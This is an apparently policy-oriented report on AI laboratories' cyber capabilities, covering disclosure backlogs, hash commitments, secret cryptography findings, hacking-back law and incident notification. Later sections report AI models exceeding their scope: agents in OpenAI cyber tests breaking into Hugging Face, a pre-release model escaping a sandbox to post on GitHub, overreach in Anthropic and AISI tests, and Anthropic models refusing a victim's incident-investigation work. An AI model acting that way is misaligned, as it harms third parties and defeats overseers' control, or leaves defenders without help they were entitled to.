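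A lab can report vulnerabilities faster by skipping the outside check. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings, or 63% of all those reported, to maintainers without this check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. This suits a large project with its own security staff, but a volunteer who gets such a report has to do the checking themselves.

Garrity estimated in the summer that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog. The same calculation with the November totals and the pace since May gives a little over four years. Neither figure is a forecast, because many suspected flaws will turn out not to be real, but the backlog was clearly growing. Garrity also found that some flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them, and that the security company Aisle had already reported one in the encryption library OpenSSL. If friendly researchers keep finding the same flaws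 independently, attackers probably do too, which makes a long backlog dangerous.

### Hash commitments

In April, Anthropic published fingerprints, called hash commitments, for flaws it could not yet describe. Its public ledger contained 7,349 such commitments on 2 November.

Suppose the secret document is the single word LOCK. A toy rule for the fingerprint is to number each letter by its place in the alphabet, multiply it by its position in the word and add up the results:

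12 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 11 × 4 = 95.

The laboratory publishes 95 in April and the word LOCK in August. Readers repeat the sum for LOCK and get 95. If the laboratory had published DOOR instead, readers would have got 151 and known that the word had changed.

The toy rule is easy to cheat, because RAIL also gives 95. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, a standard function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same fingerprint. The document must also be hard to guess. An outsider could run every four-letter word through the toy rule and quickly get a short list of candidates. Anthropic's documents include a technical description, steps to reproduce the flaw and a fingerprint of the demonstration program, which together are too detailed to guess.

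A match proves that the laboratory had the document by the time the fingerprint became public, but not that it had nothing else. If its staff had also found DOOR in April and published no fingerprint for it, the ledger wouldn't show that they had it. The match also doesn't show what anyone did with LOCK between April and August. The sum would be 95 whether the laboratory had told a friend, broken into a stranger's system or done nothing.

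Anthropic takes the dates on its ledger from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. A sceptic should therefore rely on a copy of the ledger that someone else saved.

A dishonest laboratory could also commit to hundreds of guesses and later reveal only the good ones. Anthropic's rule that it never removes a fingerprint makes this harder, because withdrawn and unrevealed entries stay visible. Anthropic still has to reveal documents on time. Nearly three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without being revealed. The ledger also lacked the one numbered flaw from the April announcement, a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic has since added to its public list.

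### Flaws that no quick patch can fix

Some flaws are hard to fix in the weeks that a disclosure deadline allows, because they are in hardware, in devices that can't take updates, or in a method that thousands of programs share. Google researchers told chipmakers in June 2017 about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors. The details stayed private until January 2018, when they came out several days early because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to Linux. Even then the fixes were partial and slowed some computers down.

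Anthropic's policy addresses flaws that affect many projects at once only in general terms. The company aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before the flaw becomes public. That is much harder when the flaw is in the mathematics of encryption, because nearly every organisation connected to the internet would need to know.

Replacing an encryption method takes years, and an attacker can record messages today and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the resulting problem in a simple inequality. Let *x* be how long the information must stay secret, *y* how long the move to a new method will take, and *z* how long it will be before attackers can break the old one. Some of the information will be exposed if

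*x* + *y* > *z*.

A hospital that must protect its records for 20 years and needs three years to change its systems is already too late if attackers are 22 years away from breaking its current method. A warning can therefore be urgent even if nobody can break the method yet.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic had published cryptographic results before. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The attack in those papers would need an astronomically large quantum computer.

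The laboratories handled another set of findings differently. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported these to the US government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

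*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This fits the joint statement, since a weakness can reduce the computing power an attack needs and still leave the attack impractical.

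On 2 December the NSA told the operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Nobody named the affected methods, and rumours spread that criminals would soon be able to empty bank accounts. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) describes the disclosure as messy and confusing, partly because people mixed up the secret findings with the lattice papers.

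Some companies knew more than the public did. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which secure most web connections, were affected (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Briefing Cloudflare early makes sense because it can upgrade a large part of the internet at once. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the experts who could explain the findings are apparently sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. The public then has to rely on the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

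The laboratories could have published a hash commitment with their statement. It would have revealed nothing about the method or the date of discovery, and would later have let cryptographers check what the laboratories knew by 5 December.

### The reported request to pause

Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). There probably was a request, since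 two news organisations reported one, but its terms are uncertain. The joint statement announced no pause, but the companies did promise stronger safeguards to keep their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that laboratories should coordinate with the government and hold back dangerous details while others prepare, but distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptographers trust a method because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded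 a company that sells encryption products, an interest the article declares.

The distinction is a good one, and the argument is convincing against a long halt but weaker against a short one. An adversary may eventually make the same discovery, but stealing it is quicker, and each new result gives thieves more to steal. Restricting the most dangerous work to a small team for a few months, while the laboratories improve their security, would do relatively little harm if other cryptographers remained free to work. The case for restriction is much weaker if the restriction has no end date or if only the government learns the results.

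### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

A laboratory that reports a flaw to the US government informs both agencies that defend computers and agencies that break into them. The government handles this conflict of interest through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the version the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new, non-public flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board of officials from agencies including the CIA and the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense then decides whether to tell the product's maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence, military or police use.

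The board weighs a flaw's value to the government against how widely people use the product, how easily someone else could find the flaw and how much damage it could do. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year. The government said it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023 but didn't say how many it kept secret, so outsiders can't tell how often the board chooses disclosure.

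The government's process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw binds only its agencies, so a laboratory may tell the maker on the same day it tells the government, without waiting for the review board. It usually should, because otherwise officials who may want to keep the flaw secret will make a decision that affects the maker's customers. Agencies can also withhold a flaw if a confidentiality agreement with a private company prevents disclosure, so a laboratory that shares a finding with the government should state in writing that officials may pass it on.

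A government agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to justify doing so to a board of other agencies at least once a year. No comparable board reviews laboratories, so they can keep an exploit indefinitely without explaining the decision to anyone.

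## Using models against attackers and for governments

A laboratory could also use its exploits on the people who attack it. Criminals and foreign intelligence services regularly misuse released models, and an unreleased one might be able to break into their servers and stop them. A government could use the same model to spy on those groups or on other governments. The targets have not agreed to any of this, so the work is legitimate only if someone else has the authority to approve it.

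### From reading logs to disabling a server

The table lists seven responses to an attacker, starting with the least intrusive. An indicator is a technical clue to an attack, such as the address of a server the attacker uses.

| Response | Whose approval it needs | Present norm for a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one's own logs | Nobody's, within privacy law and the terms that users accepted | Routine |
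| Banning accounts | Nobody's, if the terms of service allow it | Routine |
| Sharing indicators | Nobody's, once irrelevant personal data is out | Encouraged |
| Infiltrating a criminal forum | Nobody's, if the investigator only joins and reads | Tolerated within limits |
| Seizing servers or domain names | A judge's | Accepted |
| Entering an attacker's machine | The owner's, or a government's with legal authority | Forbidden to a company acting alone |
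| Disrupting that machine | The same | Forbidden to a company acting alone |

Whether a measure against attackers is legal depends more on authorization than on how much the measure does. A court-ordered seizure can lawfully shut down a whole criminal network, but logging in to one of its servers without permission, even just to look around, is normally a crime. Since 2010, Microsoft has used civil suits to take over domain names that criminals use to control infected computers. But a judge's approval doesn't fully protect bystanders. In 2014, a court let Microsoft take over domains belonging to No-IP, a legitimate service that criminals were abusing, and many of No-IP's ordinary customers lost their connections.

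Criminal forums are the most disputed case. The essay *Cyber Offense* counts infiltrating them, assuming false identities and making controlled purchases as hacking back. The US Justice Department's 2020 guidance is more permissive, and says there is little legal risk in reading a forum under an invented name. But it warns that an investigator who gets in with a stolen password, or asks members to commit crimes, may be breaking the law. Forum members often test newcomers by asking for something illegal, and a model told to keep its cover might provide it. A model would therefore need closer supervision than a human investigator, with a person approving every message it sends.

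### What laboratories do about attackers

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse of the company's models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes its best-known case. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a Chinese state-sponsored group persuaded the model that Claude was working for a security firm on defensive tests. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not report entering any of the group's machines.

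In a later review, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and its team's investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered cases up to August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

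In the case of the stolen key, the account belonged to a victim, so even a ban could affect the wrong party. The same report describes a French-speaking criminal who carelessly exposed their server's address, several access tokens for the messaging service Telegram and a proxy server's password. An investigator who finds such credentials could be tempted to go further and use them to read the gang's messages, which would be hacking back even though it takes no exploit.

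OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers may use several AI models at different points in an operation, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. A single laboratory therefore sees only part of what an attacker does, which is why sharing indicators is useful. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly about scams and covert influence campaigns, against which an offensive model would be of little help.

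Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, as well as on logs from Google's own chatbot. Google's summary, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, says Google found a criminal's zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The criminal planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. If so, Google stopped an attack by finding the flaw first, without having to enter the attacker's computers.

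No public evidence shows that any of the three companies used an unreleased model in this work. Anthropic said its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data in the 2025 case, but didn't say which Claude model. The attackers described in its 2026 report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no misuse of its Mythos-class models, apart from one case of distillation, in which someone used a model's answers to train another model.

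An unreleased model that only reads logs would be fairly safe, and it might find links that older models miss. It doesn't need internet access or reduced safeguards for this. The main risk is to users' privacy. A model that can also open network connections is riskier, because it could follow an address in the logs to the attacker's server and keep going.

### What the 2015 information-sharing law allows

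In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows a company to defend itself by monitoring its own systems and operating "defensive measures" on them. It may do both on other people's systems with their written consent. It may also share threat indicators with other companies and the government after removing personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

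The Act's definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that destroys, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to a system whose owner has not consented. A company can therefore block an attacker's traffic at its own boundary but can't break into the attacker's systems. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) describes the Act and the CFAA, the main US hacking law, as together drawing a hard line against private offensive operations.

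The Act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow its rules. It predates chatbots, and although a malicious server's address counts as an indicator, it isn't clear that every piece of evidence from a laboratory does. A long conversation in which someone plans an attack contains much more than a description of the threat, so the laboratory should extract the relevant parts.

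A stopgap kept these protections in place only until 11 December 2026, although banks, utilities and other industries wanted an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, would accept a long renewal only with an added provision on speech. On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill with another short extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The law had already lapsed several times in two years. A lapse wouldn't make sharing illegal, but it would give lawyers more reason to delay it, which matters because a server's address can be useless within days.

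### Bills to let victims strike back

The best-known attempt to loosen the rules was the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced in 2017. It would have let victims who notified the FBI go outside their own networks to identify an attacker, interrupt an attack, or find and destroy their stolen files. The bill offered a defence against criminal charges under the CFAA but not against civil suits. It failed, as did a 2019 version.

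More recent bills would revive letters of marque, the commissions that once let private ships attack a country's enemies. ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* describes a 2025 bill and another that Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced in July 2026. The 2026 bill would let the president commission private operators against foreign cyber threats and would require them to post a bond and keep records. Congress had passed neither bill when ComplexDiscovery reviewed them in August.

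The 2017 bill would have let a victim decide when to act, so a laboratory that was attacked could have used a model against the attacker the same day. Under a letter of marque, the government would at least have to choose who acts and against whom.

### The August 2026 memorandum

The White House has since moved closer to the letters of marque. Its national cyber strategy of March 2026 called on the country to "unleash the private sector", as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* recounts. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then told an audience this didn't mean companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", according to CyberScoop. On 12 August, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering a programme in which vetted companies would conduct surveillance and disruption against foreign criminal groups.

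WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes the programme as a framework for government contractors, not a right to hack back. A company must have a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The company proposes an operation, officials from both departments review it, and the company needs written authorisation before anyone acts. The officials who run the programme cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

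The programme's legal basis is untested. The programme must comply with the CFAA, but the memorandum defines surveillance operations as involving access without the owner's authorisation, which the Act forbids. The White House seems to be relying on the Act's exemption for lawfully authorised law-enforcement and intelligence work. According to ComplexDiscovery, no court has decided whether the exemption covers a private company working for an agency. The memorandum also doesn't specify whether companies would carry out the intrusions themselves or leave them to government staff, which would be much safer for the companies.

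No participating company was publicly known in August. The operating procedures were due around 11 October, but nothing requires the government to publish them. In mid-October the government was still filling the programme's leadership posts, and questions about payment and legal protection were unresolved, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026).

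An AI laboratory could join as an operator, but it is more likely to contribute a model or information about attackers. The memorandum lets participating companies collect threat information from other businesses and use it to propose targets. A laboratory that shares its logs could therefore help choose a target without accessing the target's computers. It would get no new legal protection for sharing them (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*), though the 2015 Act might cover some of the sharing while it remains in force.

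### Speed, deterrence and the wrong target

Supporters of private action can point to how fast attacks now move. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, which is usually less time than it takes to get a court order. The Russian-speaking group in the same report had AI agents watch for security products that detected its malware, then rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Blocking a malicious file does little to set back such a group, which is a reason to want measures that disrupt it more.

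But a group that can rebuild its malware automatically can probably replace a server quickly too. The Russian-speaking group already used disposable servers. Disabling a server might interrupt an attack in progress, which can be valuable, but it would do little to deter the next attack. Arresting the group's members or seizing their money would hurt them more, but private companies can't do either without the state.

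Joshua Steinman, a White House cyber official in Trump's first term, defended the memorandum on grounds of parity, saying that Russia and China already work with private hackers at scale (quoted by ComplexDiscovery). That may be a reason for the American government to hire more hackers, but it has little bearing on whether companies should act on their own judgement.

Misattribution is the most serious objection to acting alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory's investigators identify the owner of a machine correctly 90% of the time, and the laboratory launches 20 counterattacks. On average two would hit the wrong owner, and if the errors are independent there is an 88% chance of at least one. Better models may improve that accuracy, but technical skill is only part of the difficulty, because investigators can correctly trace an attack to a machine and still not know that the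 machine belongs to another victim.

Mistakes about whether a government is involved are more dangerous. The August memorandum presumes that a foreign group is independent of any state unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. WilmerHale notes that such intelligence is often hard to get. The presumption makes operations easier to approve, but it will sometimes be wrong, since some criminals also work for intelligence services. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that operations against criminal groups could lead hostile states to step up their own attacks, including on the companies involved. An AI laboratory would be an attractive target for retaliation because it has a dangerous model to steal.

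### An attack that comes through a hospital

According to Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*, criminal networks often use innocent people's systems as cover. For example, the Russian-speaking group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels to reach the hotels' guests.

Suppose an attacker has taken over a hospital's server and is using it to steal files from an AI laboratory. The laboratory can see the server's address in its logs but may not know at first who owns it. The laboratory also has an unreleased model that could break into the server within an hour.

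The laboratory can block the address and close any accounts the attacker is using. If one of those accounts belongs to the hospital, the laboratory should call the hospital before closing the account, because hospital staff may depend on the service. Other companies may block the address as soon as the laboratory warns them about it, which could cut the hospital off from the company that processes its blood tests. If the laboratory knows the server belongs to a victim, it should say so in the warning.

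Entering the server would be much harder to justify. It would probably be a crime, and the model might read patient records or disturb evidence that investigators need. The hospital's security staff would see a second intruder and couldn't know that the intrusion was meant to help. Disrupting the server could be worse, because the machine that forwards stolen files may also display X-rays. If the intrusion impaired someone's medical care, the hospital could sue under the CFAA even without the usual $5,000 in losses.

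The more permissive rules wouldn't help much either. The 2017 bill withheld its protection from anyone who deliberately gained remote access to an intermediary's computer, a machine the attacker was using but didn't own. Under the August memorandum, a company that finds it has entered a system in the United States by mistake must stop and notify the government. That rule would give a hospital in Germany less protection, although German law would still apply and American officials could not approve an operation they thought likely to injure patients. All of these rules have the same weakness: an intruder may learn who owns a server only after breaking into it.

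The best case for acting anyway is an emergency in which the attacker is about to encrypt the hospital's files and nobody there is answering the phone. Even then, the laboratory could call the FBI and the hospital's internet provider, which may be able to cut the connection under its own contract. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to remove attackers' tools from hundreds of private mail servers whose owners had not yet done so. That operation required a court and an agency with legal authority, and it still worried people who did not want the FBI changing their computers.

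If the hospital answers, an authorised manager can consent in a short email. The laboratory could then lawfully help on the server, within the limits the manager sets. In this case, having the right telephone number speeds up the response much more than having the right exploit.

### What governments can get before release

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the US government early access to unreleased models. The requested period is a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order's stated purpose is defensive. It aims to modernise government and private systems and "harden them against external threats", as quoted in WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

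The order gave the NSA and several other bodies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Involving the NSA makes sense because few others have its expertise. But the agency also breaks into foreign systems, and a test that shows what a model can exploit is useful for that too. Britain's AISI is better placed in this respect because it doesn't run intelligence operations, although it is part of a government that does.

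There is less evidence of offensive use. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed "cyber operations" among the uses of Claude at the Pentagon and other national security agencies. The phrase can cover defence as well as attack, and he did not say the models were unreleased. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Journalists reported that month that the NSA was using the model, but did not establish what for.

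American agencies have used Claude in cyber operations of some kind, and at least one agency with an offensive role reportedly had access to a model that the public could not use. No public document shows that an American or allied agency has broken into a target with an unreleased model. This is very weak evidence that none has, because such operations are normally classified and meant to go unnoticed. There is certainly demand for them. Defense One (2026) reported in April that the government had an offensive cyber "wish list" and that contractors were already bidding, though many were unsure where defence ended and offence began.

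### Limits in policies and contracts

Since 2024, Anthropic has let selected government agencies use Claude for some purposes it forbids to other customers, such as analysing foreign intelligence, but it kept its ban on malicious cyber operations for those agencies. Whether the ban covers an intrusion that a government has authorised its intelligence service to carry out depends on what "malicious" means. Anthropic could read it as covering all access without the system owner's permission, while an agency could say a lawful operation against a hostile state is not malicious. Anthropic and the agency should settle this in their contract in advance.

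OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 banned breaking into other people's systems and required the company's approval for national security or intelligence uses. Customers and the public can't see which uses OpenAI approves.

In early 2026, the Pentagon publicly disputed Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that designation in court. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's published limits covered domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and certain automated decisions. OpenAI later said that the agreement did not extend to the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, without a further change to the contract.

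Neither company's central limits in that dispute prohibited hacking foreign targets. OpenAI's exclusion of intelligence agencies comes closest, but it would not have covered US Cyber Command, the military body that conducts cyber operations. The omission may be deliberate, since a democratic government can have good reasons to break into a terrorist group's servers. But it means the most public argument so far about military AI settled very little about offensive cyber work.

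A laboratory that supplies an unreleased model for a government agency's offensive cyber operations should at least require the agency to name the official responsible, keep full records and tell the laboratory if the model acts outside its assigned scope. The agency can report that the model ignored an instruction without revealing the targets. These reports would also help the laboratory protect the model's other users.

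### Who answers for an operation

In a military operation, Cyber Command answers to the defence secretary, who answers to the president. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told Congress in April that her office oversees the policy for these operations. Under the August memorandum, one designated official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security would share responsibility for approvals. Under international law, a state is responsible for what private companies do on its instructions or under its direction or control, so a government that hires a laboratory to carry out an operation is still responsible for it.

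The laboratory can still be liable. Alston & Bird notes that the memorandum does not protect against civil claims, and other countries' hacking laws apply to operations on their territory. According to Cooper and Chertoff, a recent Supreme Court decision involving the contractor Fluor means that contractors can't claim the government's immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise. They warn that an AI agent that bypasses its limits would, by definition, be acting outside government supervision.

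This puts the risk of a model's misbehaviour on whoever operates it. A company that runs a model with a record of leaving its scope could lose its protection when it most needs it. The memorandum allows the government to demand a bond of at least $1 million, which might make a small contractor careful but is trivial for a leading laboratory. A possible lawsuit from a foreign hospital is a stronger incentive to be careful than the bond.

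Working under government direction can also affect whether evidence is usable in court. Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage* warns that participating companies may become "state actors" with new legal obligations. A private company that searches its own records on its own initiative isn't bound by the constitutional limits on police searches. If an agency directs the search, a defendant may be able to have the evidence excluded. Laboratories should therefore keep their ordinary threat intelligence separate from anything they do for an agency, and record who asked for what.

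### Three voluntary commitments

Companies and governments had agreed on some relevant principles before any of these models existed. All three of the commitments below are voluntary.

| Commitment | What it asks | AI developers among the early supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace (2018) | Prevent private actors from hacking back for their own purposes or for other private actors | Google, Meta (then Facebook), Microsoft |
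| Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2018) | Do not help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises | Meta (then Facebook), Microsoft |
| Pall Mall Process (2024) | Develop rules for the responsible sale and use of commercial hacking tools | Google, Meta, Microsoft |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was an early supporter of any of the three. Anthropic didn't exist in 2018, and both companies could have joined later.

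The Paris Call has the clearest principle on hacking back. A supporter that sent a model into the hospital's server to recover its own files would break it. The United States joined the Call in 2021, and the August memorandum is compatible with the Call's wording because the companies would be acting for the government. They would come closer to breaking the principle if a victim could in effect order a counterattack by giving a participating company the right information and waiting for officials to approve the operation.

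The Tech Accord covers supply to governments, but what it rules out depends mostly on who counts as "innocent". Few people would object to helping the police disable a ransomware gang's server. A journalist whom a government calls a criminal is a harder case, because the company has to decide whether to believe the government. A laboratory also can't honour the pledge if it doesn't know whom its customer is attacking.

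Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in response to the trade in spyware and other intrusion tools. Its 2025 code of practice asks governments to use such tools lawfully and precisely, with oversight and as much transparency as possible. The code was written with finished products in mind, such as a program that takes over a phone. As with the export rules, a narrow definition of these tools may exclude a general-purpose model, even if it can write that program on request. The developer of a specialised model such as GPT-6 Cyber would find it harder to argue that the code's principles are irrelevant to a sale.

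## Telling victims, regulators and the public

When a laboratory discovers that its model has broken into a company, the company may not yet know. It needs to find out quickly so that it can cancel stolen passwords and look for damage. Regulators and the public also need an account of what happened, but they can receive most of it later.

### Who should hear, and when

A laboratory planning work on a live system should tell the owner first, because the work needs the owner's consent. If a model only studies copies of software, the laboratory will report any flaws to the makers under its disclosure policy. The laboratory should tell a regulator that it is using an unreleased model for offensive work soon after the work starts, because officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists. It can usually wait until the model's launch to tell the public.

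After a break-in, the laboratory should tell the victim first. A reasonable limit would be 24 hours from when the laboratory has good grounds to suspect its own model, even if nobody can yet explain what the model was doing. The message should give the times of the activity, the addresses it came from, the systems and credentials involved, and a phone number for someone who can answer questions. A company that hasn't noticed the breach can't warn its own customers until it is told. It may also have legal deadlines to meet. EU data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after becoming aware of it.

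Some victims will need help as well as information. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion into its systems with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work on safety grounds, so staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders. A laboratory could offer such access in its first message to a victim.

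The laboratory can send the victim and the regulator the same short message on the same day. It can make a public statement within days, once the victim has blocked the route used to break in.

### The incidents of 2026 by date

| Case | Activity | Who detected it | Laboratory made the connection | Notice to victims | Publication | Later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 28 July: the main model's status, and accounts on other services |
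| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic, in a review of old records | 24 July | 27 July, but one victim was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July | 3 August: the name of a benchmark; September: what the models had believed |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 case | January | Anthropic, in a further review | August | By September | September | None known |
| AISI's test of several laboratories' models | 25–28 July | AISI; a software maintainer also spotted the malicious code | OpenAI heard from AISI on 3 August | Unknown | 4 August | October: Anthropic's finding of severe overreach |

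Meta's case is missing from the table because public accounts don't date the test. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, it also described a milder case, in which a pre-release model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the attack, nine days after the first break-in on Hugging Face's servers, and told the public a day later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* rounds this up. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, explains how it made the link. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown attacker had got in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI got in touch again because its staff had found Hugging Face credentials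 among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

A laboratory that runs cyber tests should check its own logs whenever someone reports an unexplained attack by AI agents. OpenAI had earlier chances to respond. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut the service down and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is now writing rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate and who decides whether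 to notify affected parties. These rules matter because the people with authority to warn victims can't do so if they haven't heard about the problem.

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It identified the cases on Friday and notified the affected organisations three days later, on Monday. Taking some time to check the facts and find the right person is reasonable, but stolen credentials can still be used over a weekend. Those three days were short compared with the three months or more that had passed since the earliest of these incidents, but they were the part of the delay that Anthropic could most easily have avoided. If a laboratory can't reach a victim, it could ask the victim's hosting provider or the national cyber emergency team to pass the message on.

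The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. Credentials that a model steals may stay valid that long, and victims won't know to replace them until they learn of the theft.

All of these delays came mostly from slow detection. A rule that measures delay only from discovery will make a laboratory with poor monitoring look prompt, so laboratories should publish both the time from the activity to its discovery and the time from discovery to notice.

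### What the corrections have in common

Within a week of identifying the cases, both companies made statements about their models that they later had to correct. OpenAI's were about whether it had planned to release the main model, and Anthropic's were about what its models had believed. Anthropic later explained that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis.

The dates and the basic description of who had broken into what proved much more reliable, although OpenAI added other affected accounts. A first report should therefore include only what the laboratory can establish from the logs and leave the model's beliefs and motives for later. This would also let the laboratory publish sooner, since interpretation takes the most work.

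### What the law requires about internal use

California and New York have passed similar laws on frontier AI. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has its own reporting duty, and companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

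| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" on the EU market |
| Internal use | A published plan for managing the risk, and regular summaries of risk assessments | The same | Risk management throughout a model's life |
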